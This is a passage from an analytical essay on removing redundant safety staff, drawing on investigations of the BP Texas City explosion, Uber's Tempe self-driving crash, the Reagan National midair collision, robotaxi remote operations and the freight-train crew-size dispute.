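The CSB found that the unit had too few staff for a startup, and it lists the lack of a second operator among the factors behind the overfilling. The root causes it identifies include budget cuts that impaired the refinery's control of major hazards, and managers' failure to give operators experienced support during the startup. It also concludes that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed how changes in personnel, policy and organisation affected safety.

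CSB does not claim that a second operator would have prevented the explosion, or estimate how much staffing contributed. The other causes it identified include broken instruments, poor training, fatigue, a vent stack with no flare to burn off escaping vapour, and the position of the trailers. Some published accounts had suggested that phone calls distracted the operator, a plausible effect of having only one, but CSB checked the phone records and found that the calls did not.

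A second operator might have noticed that liquid was entering the tower and none was leaving. The control-room display did not show the two flows together, and a tired person handling three units had little time to work this out. But a second operator would have seen the same false level reading. When the absent supervisor phoned shortly after 1 p.m., the conversation was about the tower's high pressure, not whether it was too full. Overfilling had also become normal, with the level rising above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years. These facts suggest considerable dependence between the two operators' judgments, though someone rested and experienced, with only the startup to watch, would still have had a better chance of noticing the problem.

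When CSB presented its preliminary findings in 2006, its chair blamed budget cuts for the refinery's decline. A BP spokesman agreed that the accident was preventable but said the company did not understand the basis for some of CSB's comments, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*.

Texas City is a better example of cost pressure than of a clean record. Twenty-three workers had died there in the 30 years before the explosion, three of them in 2004. Yet the refinery's recorded injury rate, which mostly reflected everyday accidents such as falls, was at its lowest in 2004. BP executives considered intervening further but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. The unit's vent system had caught fire or released a vapour cloud eight times between 1994 and 2004. Managers investigated only two of these events as safety incidents,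 and three were missing from every incident database. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

The losses exceeded $1.5 billion. If the savings in the 1994 review were annual, the losses equaled about 25 to 70 years of them. The comparison is rough because those savings covered hundreds of jobs at two refineries, and nobody knows how many of those jobs would have been needed to prevent the explosion. But it shows that a single accident can cost a company as much as it saves on staff over decades.

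### Could the money save more lives elsewhere?

A manager can accept all of this and still have a good reason to cut the role. Safety budgets are limited, and the plant can't spend the $600,000 a year on something else if it goes to someone who rarely intervenes. Suppose a tank fire would kill five people on average, and the second operator lowers the yearly chance of a fire from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent. The job then saves one life every hundred years, at a cost of $60 million. If spending the same $600,000 a year on gas detectors and safer ladders would save one life every ten years, more people would die if the plant kept the second operator instead.

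The Texas City report offers some support for this argument. Moving the trailers well away from the unit would probably have saved most of the people who died, whatever happened in the control room, and it would have cost much less than an extra operator on every shift. An automatic device that stopped the flow when the tower was too full would not have depended on a tired person's attention. Rasmussen also doubts that large safety margins are always best, since they tend to erode unpredictably under pressure, and working close to a boundary that everyone can see may be safer.

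But the comparison tends to favour preventing common accidents, because they leave plenty of data. A plant can count falls from ladders before and after it replaces the ladders, but it can only guess how much a second operator helps to prevent an accident that may never have happened there. If the operator cuts the risk of a fire from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the job saves nine lives a century, only slightly fewer than the ladders and detectors do. BP's attention to injury rates shows how easily a company can favour hazards that are easy to measure.

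The argument also works only if the plant spends the savings on safety. At Texas City, the 1999 cuts covered training, fire drills, inspection and maintenance as well as staff, and capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45 per cent in a year. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the vent system to a flare, but the refinery chose a cheaper option. In 2004, after years of staff cuts, its managers told BP's head of refining that they would rely on people where possible instead of buying new hardware. A manager who wants to replace the second operator with an interlock can avoid this by installing and testing the interlock before removing the operator.

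## Merging two jobs into one: Uber's test cars and the Washington airport tower

At BP's Texas City refinery, the explosion came about six years after two control-room jobs were merged. At Uber's car-testing programme in Arizona, a pedestrian died about five months after a similar merger. In the control tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport, one controller took over two positions just over five hours before a collision that killed 67 people.

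### Two people in a test car

In 2017 Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing self-driving cars on public roads with two employees in each. The driver sat behind the wheel, watched the road and was responsible for taking control in an emergency. The "event tagger" sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual the car or the traffic did. In *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document for the crash investigation, Fox calls the two roles pilot and co-pilot. The co-pilot also called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the base.

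In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had installed a tablet in the middle of the dashboard that let the driver log an event with one or two touches. The main account of what followed is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Uber told the NTSB that the tablet had made logging simple enough for one person to do while watching the road, and that combining the jobs was an operational decision that let the company run more test cars.

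Staffing figures in the Fox document give a rough idea of how many more cars Uber could send out with one operator in each. At the time of the crash, Uber's base in Tempe had 40 cars and 254 operators in ten teams, or about 25 people per team. A team of 25 could take out 12 cars working in pairs, or 25 working alone. The teams' shifts overlapped and the figures date from after the merger, so the real gain may have been different. Uber's stated aim was more driving. That is a kind of cost pressure even if nobody wanted a smaller wage bill, because each mile of testing needs half as many paid hours in the car with one operator.

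The NTSB accepted that the tablet made note-taking easier. But the driver now occasionally had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody replaced the tagger as a second observer in the next seat. In November Uber also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars, so from then on the driver was normally alone.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11-mile test loop. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead of it, at a place with no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene.

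The driver had started training as a tagger in the summer of 2017 and switched to working alone on 25 October. By the night of the crash, the driver had been round the loop 73 times with the car driving itself and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

| Seconds before impact | What the automated system did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looked down towards a phone |
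| 5.6 | Detected the woman about 350 feet ahead and labelled her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched its label between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Relabelled her a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Relabelled her "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
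| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer left |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay put or travel along the next lane. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to watch for them.

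A camera in the cabin recorded the driver's gaze. The driver spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads before the crash looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap earlier, on the same stretch of road as the crash. In the last three minutes, the driver looked down 23 times. The driver told investigators that the tablet had been the distraction, but its data showed no activity around the time of the crash. Records from a video service showed that the driver's personal phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

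A driver watching the road would probably have stopped in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and before that even an attentive driver might not have noticed the woman. Full braking from 44 mph takes 2.1 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

### What else was missing

Uber had designed the system to depend on the driver in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the system waited one second, in case the danger was a false alarm, without warning the driver. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

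The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car's braking avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, its engineers and Volvo's had solved both problems.

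Managers knew that drivers used phones, because between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its own rules called for dismissal. Supervisors could have caught the driver using a phone by watching the cabin video, but they seldom looked, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Nobody had ever reported this driver. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, and the tagger was the person best placed to report a driver. Merging the two jobs therefore probably weakened the camera checks as well, though the investigators don't make this connection.

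Uber's testing group also lacked an operational safety division and a manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads, though it had a technical team working on system safety. The head of operations had that duty in addition to running operations, but had no experience in safety management. Nobody outside operations had the specific job of questioning operational decisions such as the merger.

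### What the NTSB concluded about the second operator

In its probable cause statement, the NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's failure to monitor the road while distracted by the phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The statement does not mention the removal of the second operator.

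In its detailed findings, the board concluded that the tablet had simplified the work, but that removing the second person "increased the task demands on the sole operator" and reduced the safety redundancy of the tests. It also concluded that the removal made Uber's poor oversight more harmful, and that bringing back a second person, together with live monitoring of drivers' attention, "begins to address" the problem.

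These findings are about risk and don't establish that a tagger would have saved the woman's life. The board concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact, but it made no such judgement about a second person.

A tagger might not have helped much in the last few seconds. The tagger would have had to look up from a laptop, see the woman, realise that the car was not going to stop and shout. The driver would then have had to look up and brake, with both reactions taking no more than two to four seconds in total.

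A second operator would have had a better chance to help in the half hour before that. A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed a television show playing on a phone, and many drivers would not have started one with a colleague there. The NTSB seems to have had this in mind when it described the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities. But a second person does not guarantee good behaviour. Uber still required two people in each car for roughly the first half of the period in which it caught the 18 phone users. The board gives only a total for the whole period, so it is unclear how many of the 18, if any, had a colleague beside them.

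The extra work from the merger played no visible part in this crash, since the driver last touched the tablet more than 19 minutes before the impact. If anything, the driver had too little to do, which is a common setting for automation complacency.

Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018 with two people in every car. The second person took back the tagging and now also had to watch the road and the automated system. But Uber changed many other things at the same time. It kept Volvo's braking switched on, dropped the one-second delay, set up a separate safety department and installed cameras that sounded a chime when a driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited the tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's simulation, the newer software alone would have prevented the Tempe crash. The later record therefore can't show how much the second person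 contributed. Other companies' robotaxi programmes have since removed the first person as well.

### One controller for planes and helicopters

The control tower at Reagan National has a local control position, which handles planes that are landing and taking off, and a helicopter control position, which keeps helicopters away from them. An assistant to the local controller watches for conflicts, and a supervisor decides whether one person may work both local and helicopter control. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), one controller was working both at 8.48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, when an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from the airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

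The helicopter was flying south along the river on a published route. The jet was approaching from the south, and the controller had asked its crew to switch to a shorter runway, which meant turning across the helicopter's route. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. They replied that they could see it and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. The helicopter crew were probably looking at a different plane. The controller also meant to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter, but had not done so when an automatic conflict alert sounded.

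About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds during that instruction, which blocked most of it. The crew again said they could see the jet. Federal procedures called for a safety alert giving both crews the other aircraft's position and a way to avoid it, but the controller did not issue one.

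How busy was the controller? Radar and radio recordings allowed investigators to count the aircraft under this one person's control.

| Time before the collision | Aircraft | Of which helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3.5 minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

In the last three minutes, the controller made about 7.7 radio transmissions a minute, up from about 4.5 earlier. In the last two minutes, the controller spent 72 seconds talking to aircraft or listening to them.

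The two jobs also interfered with each other. An inbound American Airlines flight made its first call at the same moment as an Air Force helicopter. Its second call overlapped with one from a medical helicopter. It called a third time five seconds before the collision, which happened while the controller was dealing with that call. Planes and helicopters used separate frequencies, so two controllers, each listening to one frequency, would probably have heard those calls without interruption.

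The fullest account of the board's reasoning is its chair Homendy's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. She reports that the controller felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller, but the traffic seemed manageable again after a helicopter left the area. If two people had been working the positions, 90 seconds before the collision the local controller would have been handling seven planes and the helicopter controller five helicopters.

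The merger also took up the attention of the assistant, who was there to spot conflicts but had to monitor both radio frequencies when one controller worked both positions. When the conflict alert sounded, the assistant was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The board concluded that the notes could have waited and that the assistant should have been watching the aircraft.

### Why one controller had both jobs

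The NTSB rejected a shortage of controllers as the explanation, concluding that enough were at work that evening for the supervisor to staff the helicopter position. The tower was below its overall staffing target, with 25 controllers available for duty out of an authorised 28. But three certified controllers and a trainee were on a break when the aircraft collided, and the supervisor told investigators that nobody had gone home early. Staffing the position would have meant rearranging breaks, which controllers need. At New York's LaGuardia Airport, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that two controllers had left an hour early on the night of a fatal collision in March 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane* (2026).

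The two positions stayed combined because the supervisor chose not to separate them. Local rules let supervisors combine them at their discretion, after considering staffing, weather and traffic. This supervisor told investigators that a separate helicopter controller wasn't needed in the hour before the collision because there was only one helicopter at a time, but recordings show three to five at once in the last 20 minutes. The supervisor had been working for more than four hours, including more than two in the supervising job, and the board thought this had likely reduced the supervisor's alertness. The union agreement that guaranteed controllers regular breaks didn't cover supervisors.

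It is not known why the tower combined the positions earlier that day. In June 2024, seven months before the accident, it had dropped its requirement to record why positions were combined. There may have been a good reason. Some controllers told investigators that working both positions gave them a better picture of the traffic and less work, because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague, and on a quiet afternoon that may well be true.

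The tower's rules had also loosened over the years. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026), a presentation to the board by the head of its air traffic control group, traces the change in wording. Under the 2016 rules, the helicopter position "must be open". By 2023 it "must normally" be separate from local control, and in 2024 "must" became "should". On the day of the accident, the position was separate for less than an hour and a half. The rule changes look like drift, since each revision changed only a word or two, but the wording alone can't show whether looser rules led staff to combine the positions more often or the tower rewrote the rules to match what staff already did.

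Neither the findings nor the probable cause cites saving money as a reason for combining the positions. The FAA moved the tower down a grade in 2018 after changing how it counted traffic. Soper's presentation puts the pay gap between the two grades at up to 15 per cent and reports that the tower struggled to recruit and keep people with the experience it needed. Years of short staffing might have made it feel normal for one controller to work both positions, even on evenings with people to spare. This is speculation, and it can't be checked because the tower kept no record of why positions were combined. The evidence suggests that a supervisor left them combined because of a mistaken view of the traffic, and none of it points to cost as the cause.

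### How much the combination contributed

The NTSB gave the merger more prominence in the Washington collision than in its report on the Tempe crash. Its summary of the case, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the high workload of the combined positions among the causes, along with the lack of any process for assessing risk as conditions changed. The supervisor had a list of factors to consider but no method for weighing them. That night the factors included darkness, steady helicopter traffic and arriving planes spaced more closely than the tower had asked for.

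The board concluded that the positions should have been separate, but said only that the helicopter crew "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory" if they had been. A separate helicopter controller would still have been dealing with a crew who said twice, on a radio with poor reception, that they could see the jet, and might well have believed them too.

The main causes lay outside the tower. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and relied on pilots to see and avoid each other. After a near miss in the same place in 2013, a group of tower staff proposed removing or moving the route, but the FAA chose not to act. The helicopter was flying at about 278 feet where the limit was 200, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet too low. In the year before the collision, 49 per cent of the 523 helicopter flights on that part of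 the route exceeded the limit at some point. Better equipment on the jet could have warned its crew about the helicopter 59 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

Closing the route whenever planes were using that runway would have removed the conflict regardless of how many controllers were on duty. The NTSB urgently recommended this six weeks after the accident. It is the same kind of remedy as moving the trailers at Texas City, and a better one than relying on an extra controller. But the FAA had declined to move the route, and as long as it stayed where it was, the tower needed the extra controller.

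### What a merger does to the person who remains

Merging two jobs removes someone who might catch a colleague's mistakes and gives that person's tasks to the colleague. The two effects multiply, as they did in the hypothetical chemical plant when the remaining operator also had to answer the phone.

Managers can easily miss this because they judge a merger by the average workload. Suppose two jobs are each busy for 15 per cent of an eight-hour shift. If the busy periods are unrelated, one person doing both jobs will face both busy periods at once for about 2 per cent of the shift, or 11 minutes. If the same thing makes both jobs busy, such as an evening rush, the overlap can be as much as 15 per cent, or 72 minutes. In both cases, the timesheets show each job as quiet for 85 per cent of the shift.

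The two accidents show that the remaining person can have too much to do or too little. The Washington controller had 12 aircraft to follow and could not attend to all of them. The Uber driver was alone with a phone in an automated car that almost always drove without needing help. A study of the driver's tasks could have correctly shown that one person had time for all of them, but it would have missed the danger of having too little to do.

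Each merger removed one safeguard and also weakened at least one that remained, so counting the remaining safeguards would understate the loss. Uber kept its cabin cameras but removed the colleague most likely to give a supervisor a reason to look at the video. The tower kept its assistant but gave that person a second frequency to listen to.

An Uber driver in the middle of a trip could not get the tagger back. The tower could have separated the two positions within minutes, but only if a busy controller or a supervisor who had misjudged the traffic asked for it. The controller would have asked for relief if two more helicopters had arrived. The NTSB found no guidance at the tower on how or when controllers should ask for relief. It has since recommended that the FAA give supervisors a tool for assessing risk, and that towers log each time they combine a position with local control, and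 why. A simpler rule would be to separate the positions whenever traffic reaches a set number of aircraft. That would sometimes call in a controller who wasn't needed, but it wouldn't rely on overwhelmed people to recognize that they needed help.

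## Robotaxis: replacing the person in the car with remote staff

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each test car. Companies that now sell driverless rides have taken staff out of the car, and the remaining workers sit at desks, sometimes on another continent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a fleet of 3,000 cars with about 70 remote workers on duty at any time. If filling one seat around the clock takes five people, as at the invented chemical plant, 70 desks need about 350 people. Keeping a safety driver in every car day and night would take 15,000.

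### From the driver's seat to a desk

Companies usually remove the person from the car in steps, though some skip a step. They start with a safety driver behind the wheel, who can catch almost anything visible from the car, including mistakes the software doesn't detect. An attentive driver can brake or steer within a second or two.

The next step is a monitor in the passenger seat, where Tesla's monitors in Austin started out. The monitor sees the same road as a person in the driver's seat but typically has only a button that stops the car or makes it pull over. The button can keep a car out of a flooded street, but it is little help when the car needs to swerve round a cyclist. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing.

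After removing the person from the robotaxi, some companies have staff follow it in another car, as Tesla did in Austin in January 2026. These staff can notice the robotaxi drifting out of its lane and can reach a stranded passenger quickly. But they can't see what is directly in front of the robotaxi, a red light can separate the two cars, and one of the staff has to drive.

With remote staff only, the software usually determines when a human gets involved. Waymo's agents respond to questions from the cars rather than watching them, so they can't catch a mistake unless the software flags something as doubtful. In Tempe, Uber's software predicted a clear path until the last two seconds before the crash, which would have left a remote worker no time to help.

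Even when the car's software requests help, distance delays the response. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Images must reach the agent and an answer must come back, so a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 22 feet during transmission alone. The agent must also make sense of a scene they weren't watching. The whole exchange takes seconds, so Waymo leaves collision avoidance to the car.

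If the connection fails, the car is supposed to find a safe place to stop. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora self-driving truck would pull safely off the freeway if nobody answered its request for help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) objects in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that this assumes the vehicle can reach safety without that help.

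### What remote staff do, and what companies withhold

Senator Markey questioned seven companies in February 2026, and all seven refused to say how often remote staff step in. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much of a good safety record is due to the software.

Waymo told the senator in its letter that about half of its remote agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, where a specialist team handles collisions and calls from the police. It also said that its software resolves most of the problems it sends to agents before they answer, and can reject their advice. Waymo treats its ratio of workers to cars as a trade secret, but the two figures it has published work out at about 43 cars per worker. The ratio on the road is lower, since some cars are always parked or charging.

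Tesla's remote staff can also drive the cars. They may take control of a car that is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Delay matters far more for remote driving than for giving advice, and the senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla did not disclose its delay.

Remote staff can also turn a car's correct decision into a mistake. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was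 no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had been right to stop, and its software's ability to reject advice did not prevent the mistake.

### When every car asks at once

A hypothetical city has 800 robotaxis. On a normal day, each car needs help about once an hour, and each request takes a remote worker 30 seconds. Then a power cut puts out the traffic lights. If every car requests help at the same moment, the last one waits 30 seconds for each car ahead of it in its worker's queue. If the outage lasts, the cars keep reaching dark lights, so each is assumed to need help again after every ten minutes of driving and to stand still until it gets an answer.

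| Cars per worker | Time a worker is busy on a normal day | Longest wait if all cars ask at once | Share of cars standing still in a long outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 4.5 minutes | 5% |
| 20 | 17% | 9.5 minutes | 5% |
| 40 | 33% | 19.5 minutes | 50% |
| 80 | 67% | 39.5 minutes | 75% |

The last column jumps because a worker can just about keep up with 20 cars, taking ten minutes to answer each car once, but needs 20 minutes to get through 40. Each of the 40 cars therefore drives for ten minutes and then stands still for ten, so half the fleet is blocking the streets at any moment. On a normal day, though, the same worker is idle two-thirds of the time, and a manager could easily conclude that 80 cars would be fine.

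San Francisco had an outage like this on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. The surge also tied up the phone line that emergency services use to get a robotaxi moved. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

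More staff would have shortened the queue, but Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage so that cars don't need to request help at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This is probably the better fix for power cuts, since it works however many cars each worker handles. An earthquake or a flood might cause problems that no prepared message covers, and then the number of cars per worker would matter again. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that some of the stopped cars in San Francisco were also blocking each other. Answering requests one car at a time may not clear a jam like that.

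### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human monitor in each. Over about eight months, it reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The news site Electrek estimated that the cars had covered about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or about one crash per 57,000 miles. In many of these crashes, a human driver hit the robotaxi.

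Tesla started running cars without monitors on 22 January. The fullest crash count comes from an investment newsletter, Motorhead (2026). Its article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, based on federal crash reports up to September, lists 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The first driverless crashes date from May, so the first 14 crashes all happened with monitors aboard. At least one driverless crash put somebody in hospital. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla made that claim about its driverless cars in July. By Motorhead's count they were crashing about three times a month, so the claim depends heavily on what Tesla counts as "notable".

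Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote worker was driving, three of them after 22 January. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes the two earlier ones. In July 2025 a monitor asked for help, and the remote driver sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote driver hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph, within Tesla's speed limit for remote driving. Both cars also had a monitor aboard, so two people were responsible for each car. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

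Accounts of how much of Tesla's robotaxi fleet runs unsupervised differ widely. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* reported in June 2026 that a public tracker had recently recorded 31 active robotaxis across all cities, 14 of them without monitors. By August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) said the whole Austin fleet might be unsupervised.

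The firmest evidence is the Texas register of vehicles authorised for driverless operation. It listed 42 Teslas in June. On 17 November it listed 1,507, compared with 1,321 Waymo vehicles, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese news report. Of the Teslas, 773 were Cybercabs, the company's purpose-built two-seater, and by the end of the month there were 1,107 Cybercabs on the register. Registered cars may not be in service, and riders had spotted only 518 of the 1,107, according to Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. The register therefore sets an upper limit on Tesla's driverless fleet in Texas, but neither it nor the federal crash reports show how many cars run without a monitor on a given day.

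The Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). A crash rate can't be calculated without their mileage.

### Why the two crash rates can't be compared directly

Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless mileage through September at nearly 2 million. With 24 crashes, that is about one crash per 83,000 miles, a lower rate than the one per 57,000 miles with monitors aboard. This difference alone doesn't show that the monitors were useless.

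But the monitored figure includes only the crashes that monitors failed to prevent. If they prevented none, the software now goes a little under 50% farther between crashes than it did then. If they prevented half, the early software alone would have crashed about once per 28,500 miles, and the software now goes nearly three times as far between crashes. Both cases fit the same two crash rates, so only records of the monitors' interventions could show which is right, as in the invented shuttle bus example.

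Tesla also updated its software, moved into new cities and could choose where to run without monitors first. The estimate of 800,000 miles is extrapolated from paid trips, so it may leave out some driving. The crash counts are also small. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000 with monitors, and from one per 56,000 to one per 130,000 without.

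Tesla's driverless cars crashed less often per mile over time, if the mileage figures are right. They had about nine crashes in their first 380,000 miles or so, or about one per 42,000 miles, and 15 in roughly the next 1.6 million, or one per 107,000. Motorhead treats the rise from three driverless crashes a month to nine in August as a bad sign, but Tesla was driving much more by then.

### Waymo's record without drivers

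Waymo has far more data, all of it from cars with nobody at the wheel. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Although Waymo did the analysis itself, this is strong evidence that cars can drive safely without a human driver. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because there is only a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads.

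The comparison is with ordinary drivers, though, not with a Waymo car that also has a safety driver. An attentive safety driver might still prevent some of the remaining crashes, but the money for 15,000 salaries would almost certainly save more lives elsewhere.

Injury statistics also leave out events in which nobody got hurt. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued its city service. A safety driver would very probably have obeyed the officers. Human drivers might also have made different decisions from one another, whereas cars running the same software tend to make the same mistakes.

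### Is a person in the seat a weak safeguard?

The companies have a good argument that it is. Google, where Waymo began, ran into automation complacency in 2013 when it let employees ride in cars that drove themselves on freeways. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that cameras had recorded some of them napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. The company gave up on the product. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo still calls the plan to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit".

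Relying on a driver can also lead engineers to expect less of the car. Uber's software held off emergency braking partly because a human was there to do it. A company that expects no human help has to solve such problems before launch. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if remote staff never answer.

The argument for removing the safety driver is much stronger for a mature system than for a new one, because a driver who has to intervene every few miles has a reason to stay alert, while one who last intervened a month ago does not. A company needs evidence about its own cars to show which kind of system it has, so Tesla can't use Waymo's crash record to show that its own software is mature.

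Aurora had to reverse a cut of this kind. In spring 2025 it began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked for a person there because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed and moved an observer from the back seat to the front, but said that the truck didn't need one and that its software would still do all the driving. The observer can't do much about a sudden hazard, but might notice smoke or a strange vibration that the sensors miss.

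PACCAR could insist on this because Aurora depended on its trucks, and Aurora could comply quickly because the trucks still had a driver's seat and controls. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla would have to rebuild the car to put a safety driver back in it.

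## Freight trains: who must prove that one person is enough

PACCAR could insist on a person at the front of Aurora's truck without proving that the truck was unsafe otherwise. American freight railroads want to be allowed to run trains with one person instead of two, and they have spent ten years arguing with unions and regulators about who has to prove what first. The fullest account of the dispute is the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

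Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology took over some of the work. Diesel locomotives, for example, have no coal fire for a fireman to tend. Most American trains still have two-person crews, though more railroads have started using one-person crews.

### The engineer, the conductor and the computer

The engineer works nearly all the controls that move the train. The conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with problems such as mechanical faults. Conductors also throw switches by hand, direct the engineer when the train is pushing cars, and call out signals, so that an engineer who has misread one may notice the mistake. The conductor is therefore partly a second operator and partly a standby worker, but also has routine duties.

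The railroads' main candidate to replace the conductor is positive train control (PTC), which can stop a train automatically. It is meant to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. For those four, PTC may well be a better backup than a conductor.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, has identified eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC does not perform. Some gaps are obvious, since PTC can't set a hand brake or inspect a broken coupling. A less obvious one appears in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), the rule at the centre of the dispute, where the FRA notes that PTC won't always stop a train running at restricted speed, when the crew must be ready to stop for anything in the way. Union Pacific's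 own rules require another crew member to handle the radio then so that the engineer can concentrate, but an engineer working alone would have to do both.

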